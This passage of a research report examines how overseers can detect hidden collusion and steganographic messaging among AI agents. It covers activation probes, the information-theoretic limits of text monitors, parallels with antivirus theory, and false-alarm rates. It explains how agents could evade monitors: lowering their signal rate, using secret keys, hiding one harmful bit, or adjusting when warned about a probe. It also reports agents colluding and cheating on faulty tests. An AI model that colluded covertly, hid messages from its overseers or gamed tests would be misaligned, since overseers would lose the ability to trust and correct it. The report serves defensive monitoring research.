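| Mistral-Small-24B, committee | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Most of the signal disappeared in the main test, and much of it disappeared in the other three. The probe had apparently learned to detect an instruction to collude that wasn't accompanied by a refusal. However, deleting text produces input unlike the probe's training data, which could itself lower the probe's performance.

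Two other findings support the same interpretation. The probe flagged 59 per cent of the episodes in which the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 5 per cent of episodes with refusers. When Mohsin and Rahman ran the probe during the discussion, it usually raised the alarm in the round when the instruction arrived, before the agents had much chance to act on it.

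### Why text monitors did worse

Probes often beat text monitors in these experiments, which suggests that the text monitors miss evidence in the messages. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by estimating how well any monitor could do from the arguments agents made in public. A language model labelled which option each message supported, and three people who checked a sample agreed with 97 per cent of its labels. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a classifier given every agent's position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts at hidden coordination.

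In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the public discussion contained little evidence of collusion. The probe did better largely because the secret instruction left traces in the activations but not in the discussion.

### The precedent of packed programs

Antivirus developers face the same problem with packed programs. Suppose a company trains a classifier on 1,000 packed viruses and 1,000 unpacked harmless programs. The rule "packed means malicious" classifies all 2,000 correctly without using any information about what the programs do. On customers' computers, the same rule flags every harmless program packed to prevent copying and misses every virus that isn't packed.

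*When malware is packin' heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined classifiers that judge a file without running it. The project summary, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, reports that machine-learning products on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of scanners, raised many false alarms on packed files. Classifiers that had partly learned to recognise packing would make this mistake, but the false alarms alone do not prove that these products had.

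Classifiers for malware and for collusion between agents can both learn to detect a feature that accompanies the bad behavior in the training examples but also occurs without it. A malware classifier may learn to detect packing, which harmless programs also use. A classifier that reads agents' activations may learn to detect that an agent was instructed to collude, even if the agent didn't do so. A high score on similar examples does not reveal the error, because the feature accompanies the bad behavior there too.

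Training on innocent examples that have the companion feature, such as harmless packed programs or agents that refuse, helps, but the classifier may learn a narrower companion feature instead. Mohsin and Rahman's probe apparently did this when it used the absence of refusal. Aghakhani and colleagues found a similar weakness in malware classifiers. What the classifiers learned from packed files did not generalize to unseen packers, and trivial changes to a file could fool them.

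### Decisions and trained-in goals

To isolate an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the secret instruction and told them that taking part was optional. By a strict definition, 674 agents joined and 560 refused. All of them had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups could not rely on the instruction. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios.

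The researchers then applied this decision probe to the original colluders and refusers. It scored 0.93 with the instruction in the context and 0.73 without it, where their earlier probe had dropped to 0.61. So the activations contain some information about the decision, but not enough for a practical monitor. The best version caught 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and training on more agents did not improve it. Its most common false alarms were for honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

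Training can also give an agent a hidden goal that appears in no prompt. To imitate this, Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of the model on the replies of colluders that had acted on their instructions, with the instructions removed. They trained another copy on the replies of honest coordinators. Given the same honest prompt, agents running on the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96 per cent of the time, and those on the second never did.

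The earlier probe separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe with 0.93. The earlier probe scored almost as high (0.99) on messages that agents wrote before any of them had publicly argued for the target. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect something more than an instruction. But at the thresholds from the main test, neither would have made a good alarm:

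| Probe | Groups with the trained-in goal flagged | Groups trained on honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe | 100% | 21% |
| Decision probe | 14% | 0% |

The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have picked up the style of the colluders' replies rather than a goal. Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mainly detect an active goal of colluding that the agent has not refused, whether the goal comes from a prompt or from training. When they removed the pattern that the earlier probe looks for from the colluders' activations as they wrote, collusion succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts instead of 41 per cent. Removing a random pattern did not cause a similar drop, and adding the probe's pattern to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

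### Collusion without instructions

Nobody told the July 2026 agents to work together, so a useful probe would also have to recognise collusion that agents start themselves. There is little evidence on whether probes can do this, and most of it is discouraging.

Rose and colleagues used a set-up by Shi and colleagues in which two agents must accept or reject each other's work, but a fault prevents them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent accepted the work anyway. Three of the five NARCBench methods did no better than chance at identifying these rounds, and the best, Sorted Concatenation, had an AUROC of 0.73. A text monitor would have struggled too, since a language model that read the agents' explanations found explicit collusion in only two of the 229. Rose and colleagues are not sure that the agents were colluding, because the agents may just have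 judged the work poorly.

Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. The probe scored 0.50, which is chance, while a simple classifier that counts words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Reading the messages worked better there, as it would have on the July message board.

### Agents that know about the probe

An agent can choose its words but may not be able to change its activations. In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* (2026), Das and colleagues warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. Mohsin and Rahman report that the probe then detected fewer of them at a fixed threshold, although its AUROC hardly changed.

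Both can be true if the warning lowers every agent's score. Suppose innocent agents score between 0 and 2, two colluders score 3.2 and 3.6, and the threshold is 3. If the warning lowers every score by 0.8, the colluders drop to 2.4 and 2.8. They still score above every innocent agent, so the AUROC remains 1, but both are now below the threshold and go undetected.

In Mohsin and Rahman's test, recall fell from 87 to 71 per cent when agents knew about the monitor, and to 55 per cent when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. False alarms almost vanished at the same time. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but this requires scores from honest agents that have had the same warning. The colluders were only following a prompt, and an agent that had practised against the probe in training might evade it much better.

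### Who can use a probe

A probe needs the activations of every agent it is used on, which in practice means access to the weights of the running models. As Oxford Engineering points out, developers have this access for their own models, and so does anyone who runs an open model. A platform where other companies' agents bid for contracts does not have it. Probes therefore require more access than replay, which an overseer with the agent's prompt can carry out on a model that someone else hosts.

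The company that hosts the models could run the probe instead. If two suppliers use its models, it could score both suppliers' agents, but it may not know that the suppliers are bidding against each other. If one supplier uses a different provider, neither provider can score the whole group.

A company with full access to its own agents can usually read their prompts too, so a probe that detects instructions to collude is useful mainly when the instruction comes from somewhere unexpected. Mohsin and Rahman give the examples of an attacker who has taken over an agent, text slipped into its input, and a goal it acquired in training.

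Anthropic's interpretability team warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

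One of Anthropic's tools translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how one copy of a model is trained to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. Both copies are rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction is. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, but in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. An overseer might use the same method to check whether a receiver has recognised a replay.

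Unlike a probe, such a tool does not need to be trained on examples of collusion. Its description in words might also distinguish an agent that intends to collude from one that has only been told to.

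## What theory says cannot be detected

More computing power or better training data could correct some of the failures described so far, but mathematicians have proved that others are unavoidable, for both malware and hidden messages. A program's code determines what it will do with any given input, so the evidence against a virus is always in the file. No method can extract that evidence every time. An agent may be able to word a hidden message so that the text contains no evidence at all, and then no analysis of the text can detect it.

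### A virus that runs the detector

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and proved that no detector can always tell viruses from everything else. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. A virus writer puts a copy of the perfect detector inside a new program.
2. When the new program starts, it runs the detector on its own code.
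3. If the result is "virus", the program stops without infecting anything. It is therefore not a virus, and the detector was wrong.
4. If the result is "not a virus", the program infects another file. It is therefore a virus, and the detector was wrong again.

Cohen used the same trick to show that no program can always decide whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Each variant runs the supposed equivalence checker on the pair. If the result is "equivalent", one variant prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If the result is "different", neither prints anything, so they do the same thing. So no normalizer can be complete.

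Emulation does not avoid the problem. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* starts from the halting problem, which Nachenberg had compared to the question of when to stop emulating. Evans attaches an infection routine to an arbitrary program so that the routine runs only after the program finishes. The combination infects files only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The argument would fail if the original program were itself a virus, so Evans first redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of the files.

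### One virus that defeats every detector

Cohen's proof constructs a new program for each detector, so it leaves open whether an analyst who already has a virus could write a perfect detector for that virus alone. Cohen thought this was always possible. For example, if every copy of a virus begins with the line `1234567`, a scanner can look for that line. The virus writer can change the line to `123456`, but that produces a different virus.

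Cohen had shown that every detector fails on some virus. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, went further and showed that some viruses have no perfect detector, even after an analyst has studied them completely. Their example contains a subroutine that determines whether the virus spreads or stops. Whenever the virus spreads, it replaces this subroutine with a random program, which could by chance be any detector written for this virus. As in Cohen's proof, a copy that contains the detector runs it on itself and spreads only if the detector reports no virus, so the detector is wrong about that copy.

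The virus would hardly survive in practice, since a random program rarely does anything useful. The detector might wrongly flag a copy that runs the detector and then stops, but that copy is so similar to ones that spread that no user would object. Real scanners make far more mistakes of this kind in principle. A scanner that searches for a sixteen-byte signature would flag every harmless file containing those bytes, but of the enormous number of possible files like this, almost none exist on anyone's computer. Chess and White therefore expected that a scanner could detect their virus well enough for all practical purposes.

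### Viruses of limited length

Turing's proof and those based on it assume a computer with unlimited memory. Evans points out that a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that never stops must eventually repeat one. A scanner could in principle emulate a program until it stopped or repeated a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states, so this could take far too long.

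Spinellis (2003) considered a more realistic task, recognising the mutated copies of one known virus of limited length. Spinellis designed a virus that tests a logical formula as it spreads, such as

(*a* or *b*) and not *a*

Each copy of the virus contains a counter and a mark that starts as "false". The counter's binary digits assign true or false to each letter in the formula. Before making the next copy, the virus tests the formula with these values. If the formula is true, the virus sets the mark to "true", and the mark stays "true" in all later copies.

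| Copy | Counter | *a* | *b* | Formula | Mark in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | False | False | False | False |
| Second | 1 | True | False | False | False |
| Third | 2 | False | True | True | True |
| Fourth | 3 | True | True | False | True |

In the fifth copy, the counter is at 4 and the mark is "true". If the formula had no solution, the first copy could not have this descendant. A detector that always correctly identified whether a file descends from the first copy could therefore be used to determine whether the formula has a solution.

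3SAT, which Moser and colleagues used to disguise worms, is a version of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution. 3SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Nobody knows whether a fast method for 3SAT exists. Spinellis proved that reliably identifying mutating viruses of limited length is also NP-complete.

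NP-completeness is now a weaker reason to expect extremely long running times. Many results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, mentions that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October of that year. Spinellis's proof did not rely on it and still holds, but a reliable detector might need less time than researchers once assumed.

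Spinellis also describes a detector that avoids the difficulty by ignoring the counter and the mark and flagging every file that contains the virus's copying routine. This takes time proportional to the length of the file. It wrongly flags some files that could not descend from the first copy, such as one marked "true" whose formula has no solution. But those files would still copy themselves, so users would hardly mind having them flagged.

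All these theorems concern detectors that never make a mistake on any possible program. They do not rule out a detector that errs occasionally, or one that is reliable for a limited class of programs. Cohen already suggested accepting some misses and false alarms to catch many viruses.

### Perfect disguises are impossible too

Virus writers also face a limit. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no tool can disguise every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond what a person could learn by running it.

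The basic idea uses two programs. The first returns a secret answer if it receives a secret password, and otherwise returns 0. The second takes a program and returns "yes" if that program gives the secret answer to the secret password. Anyone who has the code of both, however well disguised, can feed the first program to the second and get "yes". Someone who can only choose inputs and see outputs would have to guess the password. The first program's code therefore always reveals something that its outputs do not.

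This result gives antivirus companies little practical help. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexample is contrived, and they leave open whether weaker disguises are possible, or strong ones for particular kinds of program. A virus writer also needs to hide only what the scanner looks for.

### Measuring the evidence in a message

Cohen's argument can apply to an agent if the overseer tries to predict from the agent's code and prompt whether it will collude. An agent with tools could run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. A monitor that reads messages has an easier task because it judges what an agent has already written, but it is limited by how much evidence the messages contain.

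Suppose an honest code reviewer writes "this morning" in half of its messages and "today" in the other half. These frequencies are a simple example of a cover distribution, the probabilities of innocent messages. A colluding reviewer uses "this morning" to mean "approve" and "today" to mean "reject". It signals approval slightly more often than rejection, so it writes "this morning" 52.2 per cent of the time.

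Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

*D* = Σ *P*(*m*) ln [ *P*(*m*) / *Q*(*m*) ]

Here *P*(*m*) is the probability of message *m* from an honest sender, and *Q*(*m*) is its probability from a sender who hides information. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For the two reviewers,

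*D* = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.522) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.478) ≈ 0.001 nats per message

Cachin proved that this number limits every test that uses only the messages. If a monitor never accuses an honest sender and reads *n* independent messages, the probability that it misses a colluding sender is at least e<sup>−*nD*</sup>. To reduce that probability to 1 per cent, the monitor needs at least ln(100)/*D* messages, which here is 4.6/0.001, or about 4,600.

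| *D* per message, in nats | Minimum number of messages |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Allowing the monitor a few false alarms changes these minimums only slightly, but actual tests often need more messages. For the two reviewers, a monitor that counted uses of "this morning" would need about 11,200 messages to get both its false-positive rate and its miss rate down to 1 per cent.

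Using a more capable model as the monitor does not change the limit. No processing of the messages, whether counting words, translating them or giving them to a language model, can increase *D*. If the colluding reviewer signalled "approve" exactly half the time, in no particular pattern, its messages would have the same distribution as the honest reviewer's and *D* would be 0. Any monitor that flagged 5 per cent of honest reviewers would also flag 5 per cent of colluding ones.

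Agents can also reduce *D* by hiding messages less often. If the colluding reviewer used the code in only one message in ten, and wrote like an honest reviewer the rest of the time, the phrase would appear in 50.22 per cent of its messages. *D* would fall to about a hundredth of what it was, so the monitor would need at least 460,000 messages. By then the pair could have exchanged 46,000 signals, ten times as many as before. Ghanem expects a similar trade-off between speed and secrecy in groups of agents, and expects that below some rate of hidden communication, a monitor without access to the models can do no better than chance. Ghanem has proposed an experiment to find that rate.

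These calculations require a known cover distribution, meaning the probabilities of different innocent messages. Cachin warns that a scheme that is perfectly secure in the theoretical model can be useless in practice. For example, a string of random characters is undetectable if innocent messages are also random characters, but no prison warden would let prisoners exchange such strings. For language models, Anwar and colleagues call the problem circular because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which messages are innocent. Normal text also differs between models. An overseer therefore cannot calculate how many messages a real monitor would need.

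### Differences that take too long to find

Cachin's limit holds even for a monitor with unlimited time. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) considers monitors with limited time, for which hidden messages can be undetectable even if *D* is not 0.

They define security by a game. A monitor receives messages from a source that either hides information in them or sends only ordinary ones. The monitor knows the method and the earlier messages, and it chooses what the source should hide. It lacks only the secret key. If it answers "hidden" for 50.1 per cent of the sources that hide something and 50.0 per cent of those that do not, its advantage is 0.1 percentage points. The method is secure if every monitor with limited time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks extremely quickly as the key gets longer.

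Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods of hiding messages exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example, because finding the primes from their product seems to take far too long on ordinary computers. The theorem has several other assumptions, which two AI agents may or may not meet.

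| Assumption | For two AI agents |
|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it |
| The agents share a secret key | They need earlier contact or another way to obtain one |
| The sender can produce ordinary messages | A language model does this anyway |
| Ordinary messages vary enough | Free text does, but a form with only one acceptable answer does not |
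| The monitor only reads, and has limited time | An overseer who rewords or replays messages does more than read |

Hopper and colleagues include actions and timing in their model as well as text, so an agent could send a message by opening a file or pausing half a second longer between words. The theorem could therefore cover an agent that signals through its choice of tools, provided these choices vary enough in ordinary work.

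Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not disprove the assumption that one-way functions exist. A method for 3SAT can take less than exponential time and still be far too slow to reverse such a function, though it might force people to use longer keys. Breaking one cipher, or every cipher based on one kind of mathematical problem, would not disprove the theorem either, because the theorem requires only that some one-way function exists. A fast method for NP-complete problems would disprove the assumption, because it could reverse every candidate one-way function.

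Hidden messages might be undetectable even if one-way functions do not exist. Hopper and colleagues argued that secure steganography is impossible without such functions, but *Provably Secure Steganography Does Not Necessarily Imply One-Way Functions* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) describes a method that is secure without any unproved assumption of this kind.

The need for a shared key is more of an obstacle. Von Ahn and Hopper (2004), in *Public-Key Steganography*, note that in models like Cachin's, two parties with no shared secret cannot communicate undetectably. They can if the monitor has limited time. Schroeder de Witt cites a 2026 method that could let two agents establish a key through innocent-looking conversation, but the agents would still have to choose the same method and settings. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent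 LLM Systems*, found that agents with tools can already build such systems but rarely choose exactly the same one without prior agreement.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a hidden message gets through if the overseer changes the text. Hopper and colleagues studied this case separately and found that steganography can survive limited interference. Schroeder de Witt says that none of the methods in his survey has a general guarantee against an overseer who deliberately alters messages. Paraphrasing may therefore stop a message that no monitor could detect, although codes carried by the meaning of the text can survive it.

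### Strategic confinement

If an overseer cannot detect or remove every hidden message, the next best option might be to limit how much information agents can hide. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the confinement problem. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which then sends a bill to the company that owns the program. The company must not learn the data, but the program could encode some of it in the amount of the bill. Sometimes the customer can prevent this by calculating the bill and letting the company accept or reject it. When that is impossible, Lampson advised limiting how much information the bill can carry.

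Schroeder de Witt argues that this advice fails if the program and its owner are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what to send and how the other will interpret it. He calls this the strategic confinement problem. The argument has five premises:

1. Some hidden channel will remain. Nobody can fully specify how a trained model should behave, so nobody can check that its messages carry nothing extra.
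2. An overseer can narrow the channel, but cannot close it completely and still let the agents do useful work.
3. A few facts or decisions may account for most of the possible harm.
4. Both agents know which ones these are, from their general knowledge of the world, so they do not have to use the channel to agree on a subject.
5. The sender can therefore use whatever capacity remains for the most harmful fact or decision.

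Limiting the amount of hidden information does not necessarily limit the harm, and in the extreme case one bit is enough to cause it. Suppose a customer's file contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts. The customer would lose $10,000 if one particular fact leaked, such as whether they are likely to default on a loan, and $1 for each of the others. A faulty program that leaked one fact at random would cost the customer about $11 on average, while a strategic program would leak the most damaging fact and cost the customer $10,000.

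A single bit can also select a joint action. If two bidders have the same two plans in mind, one in which the first bidder wins the contract and one in which the second does, they can use one bit to choose between them. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to the game theorist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1974 how small private signals can coordinate players. The form for code reviewers described earlier left room for about 3.3 bits, more than enough for such a choice.

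Limiting capacity still works if the sender is not strategic, if the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact, or if the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in that fact. An agent that can hide one bit a day would need 256 days to send a 256-bit secret key, so an overseer who changed the key every month would be safe. But if one person in 100 has a certain diagnosis, the answer to whether a particular person has it contains only about 0.08 bits on average, and reducing capacity below that amounts to closing the channel.

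The fourth premise is the least certain. The wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues supports it for copies of one model, but less so for mixed groups. The argument is stronger for agents that have long worked together than for strangers. It also assumes that the agents want to cause the harm, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that suitable goals would prevent the harm.

### Whether better models favour the overseer

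Schroeder de Witt argues that better models help both the overseer and the agents, but in different ways. A more capable overseer could interpret messages more accurately, test agents more thoroughly, limit messages more effectively and find more hidden channels. The agents can counter by obfuscating their messages, authenticating them and choosing what to send. The skills that help them do this, such as planning, programming and understanding other agents, also make them useful, so developers will keep improving those skills.

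This is a good reply if the overseer uses better models only to control messages. But it could also use them to work out in advance which facts and joint actions would do the most harm, then keep those facts from the agents or require a person's approval for those actions. Schroeder de Witt similarly recommends that companies design systems in which undetected communication cannot cause unacceptable harm.

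Anwar and colleagues make the opposing case that even perfectly hidden messages leave evidence in the receiver's behaviour. Suppose the colluding reviewer writes "this morning" exactly half the time, so the messages alone reveal nothing. Its partner also approves half of all changes unread, just like an honest partner. Only the combinations are unusual:

| | Partner approves unread | Partner reads first |
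|---|---|---|
| "This morning" | 45% | 5% |
| "Today" | 5% | 45% |

With an honest pair, each combination would occur 25 per cent of the time. *D* is 0 for the messages alone and 0 for the actions alone, but about 0.51 nats for the two together. No number of messages would therefore be enough on their own. By Cachin's formula, an overseer who compared messages with the actions that followed would need at least ten messages and their actions.

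A secret key can also hide this connection. If the two phrases swap meanings on a schedule only the pair know, every combination again occurs 25 per cent of the time. Replay tests such as the steganographic gap could still reveal the code. The overseer could also compare the approvals with something only the sender knew, such as which changes contained a fault.

Statistics help less if the agents need only one signal. With the figures in the table, an overseer who never accused an honest pair would miss at least 60 per cent of colluding pairs after a single message and action. The overseer can partly make up for this by replaying the message to the receiver many times, but only if the overseer picks out that message before the receiver acts on it.

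## False alarms and adversaries that adapt

An overseer who wants to replay a suspicious message must first find it among many innocent ones. Hidden coordination is probably rare, and if it is, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms.

### Ten conversations in a million

Suppose a company's agents hold a million conversations, ten of which contain hidden coordination. A detector with a recall of 90 per cent flags nine of the ten. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, it also wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 999,990. The table shows how many conversations it would flag at lower false-positive rates, and how long one person would take to read them at ten minutes each.

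| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 1,668 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 3 hours |

The share of true alarms is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of guilty conversations, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Better recall hardly changes the result. A detector that caught all ten guilty conversations at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would still be wrong about 999 alarms in 1,000.

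People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook how rare an event is in judging whether an alarm is true. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how this rarity affects systems that watch computers for break-ins. A site with a couple of dozen users could produce a million log records a day, and Axelsson assumed two daily break-ins that each left traces in ten records. Even if a system caught every break-in, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be true. Studies of operators at sites such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

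To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's false-positive rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, an overseer needs to test it on about 300,000 innocent conversations without a false alarm. A detector with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. The Transfer part of NARCBench has at most 36 honest runs, too few to establish such a low rate.

Nobody knows how common hidden coordination is, so the figure of ten in a million is only an illustration. The true rate could also rise suddenly, for example if thousands of agents joined one scheme. With 10,000 guilty conversations in the million, the detector in the first row would raise 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. If the innocent conversations were independent, the number of false alarms would usually vary by only about 100 from one million conversations to the next. An overseer could therefore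 notice a large outbreak from the total number of alarms, even if a single alarm were very weak evidence of coordination.

### Filters, allow-lists and shared samples

Antivirus companies also look for a few bad files among many good ones. A scanner can start with tests that need little compute, searching every file for byte signatures, and then emulate only the files that look packed or otherwise unusual.

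An overseer of agents could do the same. Suppose a filter that takes little compute has the recall and false-positive rate from the first row of the table, and passes the 10,009 conversations it flags to a replay test. If the replay test is equally accurate, about 100 conversations without hidden coordination and eight with it remain, which a person could read in 18 hours. At 46 replies per message, replaying one message from each flagged conversation would take about 460,000 replies, instead of 46 million for all million conversations.

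This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless private abbreviation might trigger both. Recall also falls with each stage, here to 81 per cent. The first stage matters most because later tests examine only what it flags, and it will probably miss a steganographic message that looks ordinary. The overseer could replay a random sample, but a sample of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the ten that contain hidden coordination.

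Antivirus companies also keep allow-lists of files they know to be harmless. A scanner can recognise such a file by its hash, a short number computed from the whole file. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. The same copy of a word processor may be on millions of computers, so one entry can prevent millions of false alarms. Conversations between agents rarely repeat word for word, so approving one rarely prevents a false alarm about another. An overseer could keep a list of approved abbreviations or standard phrases, but it would include ordinary phrases such as "this morning", which agents could use as hidden signals.

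The third aid is that companies and researchers share samples. When one company finds a new virus, others can study the same file and update their own products. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) used AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 8.5 million Android apps, most with verdicts from the scanners on VirusTotal. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the roughly 13 per cent in between. Earlier research they cite found that scanners' verdicts on an app settle after about a year.

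There is no large shared collection of real hidden coordination. The available examples are simulated cases and the records of July 2026, in which the messages were readable. Companies would find real cases harder to share than viruses, because conversations often contain customers' confidential data. Even a shared conversation might be of limited use, since the private convention needed to read it is in the receiving agent. Nor could anyone settle whether the conversation contained hidden coordination by running dozens of established detectors on it.

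### Slang that agents invent

Agents can develop what looks like a code even when they have nothing to hide. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world for observing agents over weeks rather than minutes. In a second series of experiments in this world, the company Emergence followed eight small groups of agents.

The groups soon had their own slang, as Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports. DeepSeek's models called an agent that made tools for others a "forge-smith". Anthropic's models used "name-first" to praise an agent that put its name to a statement. Mistral's models repeated "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that an agent's past behaviour would affect how others judged it. One agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", apparently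 meaning a document that three independent reviewers had checked.

Up to half of the agents' messages became unintelligible to people, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). A monitor that flagged everything it could not read would have flagged up to half of the messages. A replay test might have flagged some of them too, because an outsider that has never seen the phrase "cold hands" may react to it differently from a member of the group.

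Emergence had neither told the agents to invent expressions nor rewarded them for it. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, stresses that no evidence shows the agents were deliberately hiding anything. Emergence ran each world only once, so it is unclear how reliably such slang appears.

It is less surprising that some slang appears. Baronchelli has studied this for twenty years with a model called the Naming Game, in which agents meet in pairs, propose names for a thing and learn from each meeting. One name can spread to the whole group without a leader or a plan. Human volunteers behaved similarly in a 2015 experiment, and *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes research in which language models did too.

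A limit on message length can move agents' messages further from English. *GlossoGen* (2026) placed agents in a simulated emergency where each had different information and could send only a limited amount of text. With this limit and a chance to review what had happened, capable models developed new languages with their own grammatical rules. Newly added agents could learn the languages, and so could some models too weak to invent one.

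So an overseer could investigate such an alarm by having an outsider learn the language from old messages and then translate new ones. If the new messages are all about the emergency, the language was probably just a way to save words. The translation could still miss a code hidden in the language, just as a reader could miss one hidden in plain English.

Shared terms can also help agents do harm. Baronchelli points out that on the July message board, words such as `HOLD`, `VETO` and `STOP` became conventions that helped agents organise their projects, including the attack on Hugging Face.

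### Agreement without contact

Copies of one model can look coordinated because they make the same choices. Suppose two copies advise different departments on which of two suppliers to use, and each recommends one of them, South, 80 per cent of the time. They will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of cases without any contact. An overseer who expected them to agree half the time would be alarmed by 68 matches in 100 decisions, since two fair coins tossed 100 times would match that often in only about one of every 5,000 repetitions.

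Agents can start breaking the same rule together without agreeing to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the faulty test's wrong answer.

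Agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 133 of 408 agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The 133 agents had only their model and instructions in common, but an overseer who saw them all break the same rule at once might suspect they were coordinating.

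Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A method like BotMiner, which looks for groups that are in contact and misbehave in the same way, would probably pick out these clusters of cheaters. It would correctly detect the cheating, but inferring a secret agreement from that result would be a mistake.

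If fresh instances of the same model cheated just as often after seeing the same record, imitation would be enough to explain the cluster. The model has to be the same because models differ greatly in how often they cheat after seeing such a record. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Catching the first cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In the large networks, these warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them.

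The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes similar behaviour in a working research system, where 100 Google DeepMind agents were solving mathematical problems. Some agents learned to cheat, and the cheating spread suddenly. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools.

### Detectors that go out of date

A detector that works today may not work next year. Pendlebury and colleagues tested this on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware. Researchers usually shuffle such a collection, train a classifier on one part and test it on the rest. The classifier then trains on some apps that are newer than those in the test, which is impossible in real use. Pendlebury and colleagues also ran a realistic test, training on apps from 2014 and testing on later ones.

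They scored each classifier by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are true:

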